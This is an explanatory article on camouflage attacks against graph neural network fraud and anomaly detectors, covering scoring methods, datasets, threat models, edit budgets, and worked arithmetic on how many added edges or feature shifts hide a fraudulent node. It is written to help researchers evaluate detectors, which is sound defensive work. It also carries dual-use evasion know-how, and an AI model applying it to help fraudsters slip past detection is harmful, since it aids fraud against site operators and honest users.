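# Camouflage attacks on graph neural network anomaly detectors

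## How a graph neural network flags anomalous nodes

Graph anomaly detection is the search for unusual members of a network, such as fraudulent customers, fake accounts, and machines that an intruder controls. Many current detectors use a graph neural network (GNN), a model that computes a vector for each member by repeatedly combining that member's data with its contacts' data, and camouflage attacks exploit this step.

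Suppose two accounts on a review site are connected if they have reviewed the same product. Three fake accounts have all praised the same kettle and reviewed nothing else, so they are connected only to each other, and a detector that uses information about each account's neighbours can easily flag them. Then one of the three posts an ordinary review of a popular phone charger, which connects it to every honest customer who reviewed the charger. Most of its neighbours are now honest, and the detector may well miss it. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes this tactic, in which fraudsters post regular reviews or connect to reputable users, and the GNN then averages away their suspiciousness.

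### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes (here, accounts) and edges (here, pairs of accounts with a product in common). A node's neighbourhood is the set of nodes it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of nodes in that set. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, so row $i$ adds up to the degree of node $i$. Each node also has features, which are numbers that describe that node alone, such as the account's age or average star rating.

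Ma, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* that fake users can copy the attributes of real ones until their features are nearly identical. The detector then has to tell them apart by their edges, which show whom each user connects to.

A GNN brings the edges in by message passing. In one layer, every node fetches the current vectors of its neighbours, an aggregation function reduces them to a single vector (usually their sum or mean), and the node combines the result with its own vector. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection*, give the common form:

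$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)}\left(h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{AGG}\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \in N(i)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $h_i^{(0)}$ is its feature vector, $N(i)$ is its neighbourhood, $W^{(l)}$ is a weight matrix learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The node's vector after the last layer is its embedding. All nodes share the same weights, so one trained model can handle graphs of any size and shape (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

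In the charger example, suppose the weight is ½, the aggregation is the mean, and each account has one feature, newness, which runs from 0 for the oldest account on the site to 1 for one opened today. The three fake accounts have newness 0.9. The six honest customers who reviewed the charger each have newness 0.2, and they all share edges with one another. Before the disguised account reviews the charger, averaging changes nothing because each account's neighbours have the same newness as it does. After the review, the disguised account has eight neighbours, two at 0.9 and six at 0.2. Their mean is 0.375, so the account's value drops from 0.9 to ½(0.9 + 0.375), or about 0.64.

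| Account | Feature | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disguised fake account | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Its two accomplices | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The six honest customers | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The second layer repeats the step on the output of the first. The disguised account now averages over neighbours whose values are already averages, and its own value falls further, to 0.53. In general, after $k$ layers a node's vector carries information from every node within $k$ steps of it. The accomplices therefore drift towards normal even though they have posted nothing new, because they are two steps away from the honest customers. The honest customers now look slightly more anomalous than before, although they have done nothing new either.

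Adding layers can make anomalies harder to distinguish from normal nodes, because repeated averaging makes all embeddings alike, a problem known as oversmoothing. Dou and colleagues found that extra layers barely helped their detector and used a single layer.

### From embedding to score

A detector computes an anomaly score from each node's embedding and flags the node when the score passes a threshold. The embeddings that score below the threshold make up the normal region. The scoring method determines the shape of this region and what an attacker must do to keep a node inside it.

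The most direct anomaly score is the distance $\|h_i - c\|$ between a node's embedding $h_i$ and a centre $c$ chosen among the embeddings of normal nodes. Training first pulls the normal embeddings into as small a ball around $c$ as it can. Some versions use one centre for each community in the graph and take the distance to the nearest. In the example, suppose the centre is at 0.2, where the honest customers were before the charger review, and the detector flags nodes at a distance of 0.4 or more. The disguised account started at a distance of 0.7. With one layer, its distance falls to 0.44, and the detector still flags it. With two layers, its distance is 0.33 and the detector misses it, but still flags its accomplices, at 0.63.

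DOMINANT, a detector from 2019, uses reconstruction instead. A GNN compresses the graph into embeddings, and a second part of the model tries to rebuild each node's features $x_i$ and its row $a_i$ of the adjacency matrix from them. The node's anomaly score is the weighted sum of the two reconstruction errors, $(1-\alpha)\|a_i-\hat{a}_i\| + \alpha\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the features relative to the edges. This works if the model learns the patterns that most nodes follow and rebuilds rare ones badly. An anomaly with common features and common-looking edges is therefore easy to rebuild and scores low.

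CoLA (2021) detects anomalies by measuring how well a node fits its surroundings. It samples a small subgraph by a random walk from the node, averages the embeddings in that subgraph, and trains a function to give a high value when a node is paired with its own subgraph and a low value when it is paired with another node's. The anomaly score is the second value minus the first, averaged over many samples, so a node that fits its own surroundings no better than another node's gets a high score. A simpler related measure, local affinity, is the average similarity between a node's embedding and those of its neighbours. Scores of this kind depend on the neighbourhood context, meaning the aggregated features of a node's neighbours compared with the node's own.

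If some frauds have already been labelled, the detector can be an ordinary classifier. A small network on top of the embedding outputs a probability of fraud, and training adjusts this network and the GNN together until the probabilities match the labels. The classifier learns the boundary between fraudulent and normal nodes from the labelled examples, so it doesn't need to assume that the two lie far apart. CARE-GNN, the detector of Dou and colleagues, also filters out dissimilar neighbours before it aggregates. Labelling enough frauds takes a lot of work. *CRoC* (Xie, Tam and Lau, 2025) gives the example of DGraph, a loan network with 3.7 million nodes, where experts who annotated 1% of all nodes would find only about 155 anomalies.

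Before any of these, analysts wrote structural features by hand, such as how many edges a node has and how densely its contacts connect to each other. Ma and colleagues describe that work as laborious and poor at catching unknown kinds of anomaly, but it is still done. *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) adds nine graph-structural signals to the features of several datasets before training. In the charger example, the disguised account's degree jumped from 2 to 8, a change that mean aggregation discarded but a simple count of edges would keep. According to Ma and colleagues, honest users rarely build connections to large numbers of other honest users, so edges that hide an account from one score can make it stand out on another.

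### Datasets and measures

Four datasets come up again and again.

| Dataset | Nodes | Share anomalous | What counts as an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 45,954 reviews | 14.5% | A review that Yelp's own filter marked as spam |
| Amazon | 11,944 users | 9.5% | A user with under 20% helpful votes |
| Ethereum phishing (XBlock) | about 153,000 wallets | 0.7% | A phishing wallet |
| Reddit | about 11,000 users | 3.3% | A banned user |

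The last column may not be fully reliable. A fake review that got past Yelp's filter appears in YelpChi as an honest one, and a Reddit manipulator who was never banned appears as a normal user. The most successful camouflage is therefore labeled normal, and a detector that flags it gets a lower score.

The same dataset name can also refer to different graphs. Dou and colleagues built three sets of edges for YelpChi, joining reviews by the same user (49,315 edges), reviews that give the same product the same star rating (3.4 million), and reviews of the same product in the same month (573,616). Bayram and Cordy use only the same-month edges, while *Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection via Prototype-Based Distillation* (2026) uses only the same-user edges. In *GCTAM* (2026), "Amazon" means the graph that joins users who reviewed the same product, and separate datasets, "Amazon-all" and "YelpChi-all",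 merge all the relations. The choice of edges matters for camouflage because a detector that relies on neighbours being alike has a much easier task on YelpChi's same-user edges than on its same-month edges. According to figures that Dou, Liu and colleagues posted with their code, about 91% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are also fraudulent on the same-user edges, compared with about 18% on the same-month edges.

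The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal nodes that it flags by mistake. Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal node. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

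AUROC can make a detector look much better than it is in practice, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, while an operator has to pick one. Bayram and Cordy therefore also report the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. They set the threshold so that 5% of a held-out group of legitimate nodes exceed it, which requires no fraud labels, and then measure the share of attackers above it. In one of their tests on Reddit, where attackers link to well-connected legitimate users, a graph attention network (a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) has an AUROC of 0.82 but a TPR of 5.2%, so it flags attackers about as often as legitimate users. DOMINANT reaches an AUROC of 0.93 in the same test but still misses nearly half of the attackers at 5% FPR.

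Even a 5% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. On the Ethereum graph, it means roughly 7,600 false alarms, compared with about 1,070 phishing wallets, so a detector that caught all of them would be wrong in about seven out of eight alarms.

In results on real anomalies that Qiao and colleagues gathered in 2024, DOMINANT had an AUROC of 0.539 on YelpChi and CoLA had 0.480, both about as good as guessing, while classifiers trained on fraud labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. On Amazon, CoLA scored 0.261, so it usually ranked fraudsters as more normal than honest users. On Reddit, even the label-trained classifiers scored only 0.53 to 0.68. These numbers come from different papers with different set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two groups on YelpChi is large.

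### Two meanings of camouflage

Any disguising by the fraudsters in those 2024 results happened before the data was collected, and no researcher had tampered with the graphs. The first meaning of "camouflage" in the literature is that anomalies in the data already resemble normal nodes. Qiao and colleagues list this among the inherent difficulties of the field. Xie and colleagues divide it into feature camouflage, as when a money launderer declares the same personal details as everybody else, and behaviour camouflage, where a few malicious interactions are hidden among many harmless ones.

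The usual evidence for camouflage is weaker than it seems. Dou and colleagues measured how often connected nodes have the same label, and took a low figure as a sign that fraudsters had camouflaged themselves successfully. The similarity scores in their paper were wrong. According to the corrected scores, with all relations merged, 18.4% of a fraudulent node's neighbours in YelpChi and 7.2% in Amazon are also fraudulent. But 14.5% of all nodes in YelpChi and 9.5% in Amazon are fraudulent, so random edges would give similar figures. The researchers, rather than the fraudsters, also decided that two reviews from the same month should share an edge. The figures do show that a GNN that averages over neighbours will struggle on these graphs, but not that fraudsters were hiding.

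Only the second meaning describes a camouflage attack. An attacker deliberately changes edges or features, or adds nodes, so that a particular anomalous node, the target node, scores as normal. In the strongest attacks, the attacker optimises these changes against the detector itself.

Bayram and Cordy's experiments show that results on constructed camouflage do not carry over to the camouflage of real offenders. Their detector has an AUROC of at least 0.96 against four attacks that they constructed on the Ethereum and Reddit graphs. Against the phishing wallets and banned users already in the data, with the neighbourhoods these had built up over time, its AUROC is 0.84 on Ethereum and 0.54 on Reddit, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The constructed attacks also follow fixed recipes, such as linking to the ten legitimate nodes with the highest degree. An attacker who searches for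 the changes that lower the anomaly score most, within the same limit on edges, can do at least as well, because the search includes these recipes.

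## Stating what the attacker can change

An AUROC of 0.96 under attack means little unless the evaluator also states what the attacker could do, such as whether they could add ten edges or a hundred, and whether they knew how the detector worked. This statement, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, timing, access and budget, which an evaluator can specify in that order.

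### Goal, knowledge, timing and access

A camouflage attack aims only for a missed alarm, but some published attacks have a broader goal. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) presents BETA, which alters the readings of a few sensors to mislead the detector about another sensor. Either a hidden anomaly or a false alarm counts as a success. The F1 score combines both kinds of error, so BETA's effect on it doesn't measure how many anomalies the detector missed.

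An attacker with full knowledge (a white-box attacker) has the trained weights and can compute the score of any graph. BETA's attacker has partial knowledge. They know which sensors the detector treats as connected and can query it, but they don't know its weights or training data, so they train a surrogate model on its outputs and plan the attack on the surrogate. An attacker who can only query the detector doesn't know the graph either. It makes sense to test full knowledge first, because an attacker who knows more can do everything that one who knows less can do. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) assume full knowledge for this reason in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, a study of money laundering. If a detector is tested only with a surrogate, it can look robust when the attack failed because the surrogate was a poor copy.

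An evasion attack edits the graph after the detector is trained, so the detector stays fixed, while a poisoning attack edits the graph before training and can therefore change the detector itself. Detectors such as DOMINANT usually train on the same graph that they score, so camouflage already in the graph affects the fit whether or not the attacker planned it. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), who introduced the Nettack attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, made the same point about node classifiers and retrained the classifier on the edited graph before measuring success.

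Confusing the two can produce impressive but meaningless results. In many evasion tests, the model trains on a clean graph that already contains the test nodes, and the attacker then edits that same graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a defender can pass such a test perfectly, without losing accuracy, by storing the clean graph and ignoring every later edit. One of the GNNs they trained came close to a perfect result by memorising which features went with which label. Ignoring later edits is useless on a real site, where they include all new legitimate activity. The training graph therefore has to exclude the test nodes.

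Access means which parts of the graph the attacker can change. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. The attacker can change only the features of attacker nodes and edges with an attacker node at one or both ends. In BETA, the target is a well-guarded sensor and the attacker controls only other sensors. In fraud, by contrast, the attacker usually controls the target account and perhaps a few accomplices, but no honest accounts. Bayram and Cordy let the attacker choose the target's features and edges but not the features of the existing nodes around it. A detector that compares accounts with their neighbours depends on this limit. An attacker who buys or hacks old accounts gets round it because they then control some of the neighbours.

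### The set of allowed graphs

Access and budget together define a set $\mathcal{B}(G)$ of graphs that the attacker can produce from the original graph $G$. If the detector has weights $\theta$ and gives node $v$ the anomaly score $s_\theta(v; G)$, the attacker wants the graph in this set that gives the target the lowest score:

$$\min_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} s_\theta(v; G')$$

The attack succeeds if this minimum lies below the threshold. In a poisoning attack, $\theta$ results from training on $G'$, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The threshold can also change if the operator resets it after training.

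Attackers can rarely compute the minimum exactly, except against simple linear detectors. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ ways to add five edges to a single review in YelpChi, so an attack searches a small part of the set and reports the best graph it finds. It can miss graphs that do much more damage. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) studies fraud detectors on graphs with several kinds of edges. Adding a more thorough search to the paper's existing attacks lowered AUROC under attack by a further 0.108 at the median for ordinarily trained nonlinear detectors.

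For edges, the usual budget counts flips. A flip adds an edge where there is none or deletes one that exists. If $A$ is the original adjacency matrix and $A'$ the edited one, the L0 norm $\|A'-A\|_0$ is the number of entries that differ, and an edge budget of $\Delta$ gives the set

$$\mathcal{B}_\Delta(A) = \{A' \in \{0,1\}^{n \times n} : A' = A'^{\top},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|A'-A\|_0 \le \Delta\}$$

The factor ½ is needed because an undirected edge appears twice in the matrix, as $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) avoids it by summing only over pairs with $i<j$, which gives the same count. Some papers are less explicit. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) applies the L0 norm to the full matrix of flips without the factor, yet describes the budget as a number of edges. Anyone who reruns an attack should check the code, because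 a budget of 10 may mean 5 edges.

Changes to payment data need a different unit from the flip, because a matrix of zeros and ones can't represent the removal of one payment out of several between the same two accounts. In the laundering data that Heijmans and colleagues use, more than half of the account pairs with any payments have several. Their unit is the rewire, which sends an existing payment to a different recipient without changing its sender, amount or time. On an ordinary graph, a rewire would count as two flips.

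A limit on how much the attacker can change an account's features has to specify a norm, which measures the size of the change. Suppose the attacker changes an account's three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, from (0.9, 1.0, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.8, 0.2).

| Norm of the change | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many features changed | 2 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance between old and new features | 0.22 |
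| L∞ | Largest change to any one feature | 0.2 |

A budget sets a maximum for one of these values. Which value it limits matters more when there are many features. BETA may alter five sensors, each with 100 recent readings as its features, and may shift every reading by up to 0.1 on the same 0-to-1 scale. If it shifts all 500 readings by 0.1, the L2 distance is $0.1\sqrt{500}$, or about 2.2. An L2 budget of 0.1 would let the attacker shift only one reading by the full 0.1.

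Attackers who can change both edges and features need either a budget for each or a shared one. Zügner and colleagues use a shared budget for features that are all 0 or 1, adding the number of changed features to the number of flipped edges and capping the total at $\Delta$. This treats changing one keyword in a profile as being as hard as changing one connection, which is rarely true. Separate limits, such as $\tfrac12\|A'-A\|_0 \le \Delta$ and $\|X'-X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ for the matrix $X$ of all node features, avoid having to decide how feature changes compare with edge flips. Injected accounts need a further limit on their number.

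### How this differs from changing an image

Researchers took this way of measuring attacks from image recognition. There, the allowed set is a ball around the original image, meaning every image whose pixels differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm. The radius $\varepsilon$ is small enough that people can't see the difference, so an altered picture of a cat still clearly shows a cat.

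Some of this carries over to graphs. The tester still looks for the worst case within a set, and a detector that withstands all changes within a budget of ten also withstands those within a budget of five. For numerical features, the set is the same kind of ball.

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't directly follow the gradient of the detector's score in small steps, as they could when changing a pixel's brightness. A common workaround is to let each flip (adding or removing an edge) take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, keep the sum of these values within the budget, and convert them into whole flips at the end. This conversion can make the attack less effective.

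Editing one image also doesn't change the classifier's output for other images, but one edge in a graph can change the score of every node within reach of the GNN's layers, as the charger review did for the accomplices and the honest customers. A tester who attacks each target separately should therefore also apply all the edits at once and rescore every node. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim did this and found that the AUROC differed from the separate results by 0.001 on average, but by up to 0.051 in individual cases.

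Finally, the effect of a fixed number of edits depends on how many neighbours the node already has. If an account has 3 neighbours and gains 3 more, the new ones make up half of its neighbourhood. If it has 300, they make up about 1%. If it has none, a single new edge determines its entire neighbourhood. Nodes without neighbours are common among fraudsters. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim report that 82% of the fraudulent reviews in YelpChi have no neighbours on the same-user edges.

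### Why a global budget needs a limit per node

Many studies set the edge budget as a percentage of all edges in the graph. On Cora-ML, a citation network that researchers often use as a test case, a 5% budget allows 798 flips, while the average node has fewer than six neighbours. Gosch and colleagues found that when an attack has only a global budget, most of the nodes it succeeds against have had more edges changed than they originally had. Fraud graphs have the same problem. On YelpChi's same-month edges, a 5% budget allows about 28,700 flips, while the average review has 25 neighbours. An attacker who used the whole budget on one review could connect it to more than half of the dataset.

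The remedy is to add a local budget $\Delta_i$ for each node $i$:

$$\sum_j |A'_{ij} - A_{ij}| \le \Delta_i \quad \text{for every node } i$$

Gosch and colleagues set the local limit $\Delta_i$ to half the node's degree, rounded down, on most of their datasets. On Cora-ML, a standard GNN classified 82.5% of nodes correctly before the attack. An attack with a global budget of 25% of the target nodes' edges reduced this to 38.0%, or to 48.5% when the local limits also applied. The limits also affect defences that train on attacked graphs. Without the limits, one GNN trained this way learned to ignore the graph almost entirely, which made it robust but defeated the purpose of using a GNN.

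Limiting edits to half a node's degree is a poor rule for fraud. A new account with one neighbour would be allowed no edits, even though its owner could post ten reviews tomorrow. An absolute limit, based on what an account can do in a given time, is more realistic.

If several accounts work together, the evaluator also has to decide whether each has its own budget or they share one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that a gang with a shared budget never needs more per member than one with separate budgets to make a graph-based detector do no better than one that ignores the graph. This is because the gang can use more of a shared budget on the accounts that are hardest to hide.

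### Limits other than a count

An attack may stay within its budget and still look strange, so some researchers also require that the edited graph resemble the original. Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018) compares the graph's degree distributions before and after the attack. It fits a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, to each and rejects an edit if two separate exponents fit noticeably better than one shared exponent. It also lets a node acquire a new feature only if that feature already tends to occur with the node's existing ones. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack.

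The degree test restrains the attacker very little. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that someone could rewire the whole graph without changing its degree distribution by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges. The test can also miss changes an analyst would notice at once, such as the jump in the disguised account's degree after the charger review, because one such jump barely affects the overall distribution on a site with thousands of accounts.

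Heijmans and colleagues tried a statistic more closely tied to money laundering. Launderers often send money back and forth between two accounts or around a loop of three, so the researchers penalised their attack for changing the number of these cycles. On synthetic graphs, a small penalty greatly reduced the change in cycle counts and lowered the attack's effect on PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare anomalies) by less than one percentage point. An attacker who knows which statistic the defender monitors can apparently limit changes to it while losing almost none of the attack's effect.

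A test is more informative if the attacker can do only what a real criminal could do. In their laundering tests, Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker rewire only illicit payments, and only to accounts that are involved in laundering at some point. They state the budget as a share of illicit payments, not of all payments. PR-AUC fell by less than 5% when the attacker rewired up to 5% of illicit payments, and by up to a fifth when it rewired half of them. Even this threat model favours the attacker, because it assumes that all launderers in the data belong to one organisation.

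Edits also differ in price. Reviewing a popular product costs almost nothing, while getting hold of an old account with a good history is expensive. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim therefore replace the count with a bill. If the attacker adds $b_r$ edges and deletes $k_r$ edges of type $r$, at prices $c_r^+$ and $c_r^-$, the budget $B$ requires

$$\sum_r \left(c_r^+ b_r + c_r^- k_r\right) \le B$$

One study tested a GNN with separate weights for each type of edge on YelpChi, where its AUROC was 0.915 before any attack. When each same-user edge used little of the attacker's budget, a budget of 2 was enough to reduce the AUROC to 0.043, far worse than guessing. When each of these edges used much more, the AUROC was still 0.639 at a budget of 20. A neural network that ignored the graph scored 0.836 throughout. The researchers chose these amounts as scenarios and did not measure them, so the results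 show that the amounts can determine whether the graph is worth using, but not whether it is worth using on Yelp.

On review sites, edges follow from shared products or users, so one action can create or remove many of them. The single charger review in the example created six edges, and a review of a bestseller might create thousands. Yet the attacker can't choose which of the product's other reviewers to connect to. A budget in edges is therefore too strict, because one review can exceed it, and too lax, because it lets the attacker pick individual edges. It's better to count reviews and rebuild the graph after each one.

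### Whether a fully camouflaged node is still an anomaly

Slightly changing the pixels in a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat, but a node may no longer be anomalous when most of its connections are new. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues measured how often an edit changes the correct answer. They generated graphs with two classes of nodes, in which nodes of the same class were about four times as likely to share an edge as nodes of different classes. Because they knew the rule that generated each graph, they could calculate any node's most probable class exactly. They then connected each target to nodes of the other class and checked whether its most probable class had changed.

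The table gives the percentage of targets for which it had. The columns differ in how informative the features are, measured by the best accuracy a classifier can reach from features alone.

| Edges added to the target | 51% accuracy | 68% accuracy | 83% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 1.7 |
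| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 3.4 |
| The target's degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 9.1 |

Nodes in these graphs have about four neighbours on average, so three or four new edges are a large change. For this reason, Gosch and colleagues call an edited graph adversarial only if the classifier was correct before the edit, the most probable class stays the same, and the classifier's prediction changes. If the most probable class changes but the prediction doesn't, they call the classifier over-robust, which they regard as a defect.

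Fraud doesn't quite fit this scheme. In the synthetic graphs, each node's class was assigned at random before it had any edges, so later edits change only the evidence about that class. An account that took money for a fake kettle review is likewise fraudulent no matter how many chargers it reviews afterwards. Heijmans and colleagues also keep the illicit label on a rewired payment, because it still moves money between criminal accounts.

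The answer is different if the account's owner deletes the fake review and from then on posts only honest ones. The harm has stopped, so a detector is right to lower the account's score. A threat model should therefore exclude edits that undo the fraud, and simply counting flips doesn't exclude them. In the kettle example, the fake accounts share edges only because of the fake reviews, so they can't remove these edges without taking down the reviews they were paid for. But on a graph that connects accounts by shared device, a fraudster can buy a new phone to remove the edge between the same accounts and continue the fraud.

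The synthetic results point to a real limit even when the harm is unchanged. If a fraudulent account and an honest one have the same features and equivalent surroundings, a GNN gives them the same score, so it can't flag only the fraudulent one. Over-robustness may then be welcome because the detector still catches the fraudster, but it also raises false alarms on honest accounts that look the same. Once an attacker has erased all the evidence in the graph, the operator needs other data, such as payment records, more than a better GNN.

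### A threat model for a review site

Here is a complete threat model for the site in the charger example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Goal | One target account scores below a threshold that flags 5% of honest accounts. Its paid kettle review stays online, and the account counts as fraudulent throughout. |
| Knowledge | Full knowledge of the detector. A second test gives the attacker only the public reviews and the ability to see which accounts the site suspends. |
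| Timing | Evasion: the site trained the detector before the attack and keeps it fixed. A second test retrains it on the edited graph. |
| Access | The attacker owns the target and its two accomplices, and has no control over honest accounts. |
| Edge budget | Up to 5 new reviews per account and 10 in total, within one month. Edges follow from the reviews. |
| Feature budget | Average rating and number of reviews change only through the new reviews. The attacker can't change an account's age. |

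If $R$ is the set of existing reviews, $R'_i$ the set of new reviews from account $i$, $R'$ all the new reviews together, and $G(R)$ the graph that the site builds from $R$, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{R'} s_\theta\big(v; G(R \cup R')\big) \quad \text{with } |R'_i| \le 5 \text{ and } \sum_i |R'_i| \le 10$$

Ten reviews of products with 300 reviewers each could create about 3,000 edges, far more than half the degree of any account involved. The site can use its own logs to set realistic limits. If 99% of honest accounts as old as the target post no more than five reviews a month, an attacker who posts more will stand out by that count alone.

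## Calculating how far a budget moves an embedding

Whether ten reviews are enough to hide an account depends on how the detector combines the account's features with its neighbours' features. If the detector averages them and measures the result's distance from a centre, a few lines of arithmetic give a first estimate.

### One layer of averaging

This calculation uses a one-layer GNN that averages a node's features with those of its $d$ neighbours, weighting all $d+1$ vectors equally. It leaves out the weight matrix and the nonlinear function for now. The normal centre is at zero, and the target's embedding $h$ lies at distance $D$ from it. The detector raises an alarm when an embedding is farther than $r$ from the centre. Training makes $r$ just large enough to include nearly all normal nodes.

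If the attacker adds $k$ neighbours whose features average to $\bar z$, the embedding moves by

$$h' - h = \frac{k}{d+1+k}\,(\bar z - h)$$

Adding neighbours to a node moves its embedding in a straight line towards the new neighbours' average. The fraction of that distance it moves equals the new neighbours' share of the enlarged neighbourhood.

Suppose $D=3$, $r=1$ and $d=4$. The five vectors add up to 15 units in the target's direction. New neighbours at the centre add nothing to this total but increase the number of vectors being averaged. With $k$ new neighbours, the attacker needs $15/(5+k) \le 1$, so $k$ must be at least ten.

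The attacker needs fewer neighbours if they lie on the far side of the centre. In the charger example, these would be accounts even older than the typical honest customer. If each lies 2 units beyond the centre, it subtracts 2 from the total as well as adding 1 to the count. The condition becomes $(15-2k)/(5+k) \le 1$, and four neighbours are enough. Honest accounts can lie this far out even though the radius is only 1, because features usually vary more than their averages do.

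An attacker who leaves the edges alone has to shift the target's own feature by 10 units, because only a fifth of the shift reaches the embedding. An attacker who also controls two of the neighbours can split the 10 units across the three accounts.

One inequality covers all these cases. The five vectors exceed the alarm radius by 2 on average, or by $(d+1)(D-r) = 10$ in total, and the attacker has to remove this excess. A new neighbour that lies $a$ units beyond the centre removes $r+a$, and shifting the target's own feature by $s$ removes $s$:

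$$k\,(r+a) + s \ \ge\ (d+1)(D-r)$$

With $a=2$, the inequality becomes $3k+s \ge 10$, so three edges plus a feature shift of 1 unit also reach the boundary. When features have many dimensions, it describes the attacker's best case, because a neighbour that isn't directly opposite the target removes less.

Deleting an edge helps the attacker only if the neighbour at the other end lies outside the radius. Suppose the total of 15 comes from two accomplices at 6 each, and the target and two honest neighbours at 1 each. Deleting the edges to both accomplices lowers the average to 1, and the target escapes detection. But if all five vectors lie at 3, the average stays at 3 however many edges the attacker deletes.

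Adding edges was also far more effective than deleting them when Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, tried every possible change to a single edge of each node in two citation networks. Adding one edge was enough to change the predicted class of 79.6% of nodes in Cora and 84.7% in Citeseer, while deleting one was enough for only about 14% in each. Every node that could be flipped by a deletion could also be flipped by an addition.

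### The effect of degree

The excess grows with the number of vectors in the average, so a well-connected target is harder to hide. With $D=3$ and $r=1$ throughout, the attacker needs:

| Target's neighbours before the attack | New neighbours at the centre | New neighbours 2 units beyond it | Shift of own feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 49 | 100 | 34 | 100 |

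The first row matters in practice because most fraudulent reviews in YelpChi have no neighbours on the same-user edges, so one well-chosen edge could hide such a review.

A budget of five edges can hide the target with 4 neighbours but not the one with 49. A budget set as a percentage of degree largely removes this difference because both targets need about two new edges for every three vectors already in the average.

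Tests on citation networks show the same dependence on degree. On Cora, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports an average misclassification rate under attack of nearly 0.9 for nodes with one neighbour and a negligible rate for nodes with 14 or 15. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the fewest edge changes needed to flip each node's predicted class, and this number also rose with degree. An average over all targets can therefore hide a group of nodes on which almost any attack succeeds.

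### When the node's own features have a fixed weight

In the charger example, the account's own feature had a weight of ½ however many neighbours it gained. Under that rule, with all five vectors at 3, adding neighbours at the centre can never hide the target, because its own feature alone keeps the embedding at 1.5 or more. If the added neighbours are 2 units beyond the centre, the attacker needs 16 edges instead of 4. But the target's own feature also has more weight, so shifting it by 4 units is enough to hide the target, compared with 10 before.

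Many current GNNs separate a node's own vector from its aggregated neighbours in this way. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses layers with a different weight matrix for each. Its tool can check sum, max and mean aggregation exactly. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves that a fixed weight above $1/(d+1)$ on the node's own vector reduces the damage from an edge change. The proof covers a two-layer linear network on a graph where neighbours tend to share a class. Fraud graphs often lack that property, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on it.

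### Graph convolutional networks

A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most widely used GNNs, replaces the equal weights with

$$w_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u n_v}}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of neighbours of node $u$ plus one for the node itself. These weights don't generally add up to 1, so the result depends on where the features have their zero point. The numbers below assume that it is the normal centre.

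If all five nodes in the example have four neighbours, every weight is ⅕ and the target again starts at distance 3. Hiding it with neighbours at the centre now takes 30 edges instead of 10, because the weights of its old neighbours shrink only with the square root of $n_v$. With neighbours 2 units beyond the centre, the number depends on how many other edges each of them has:

| Other edges of each new neighbour | New neighbours needed |
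|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 98 | 11 |

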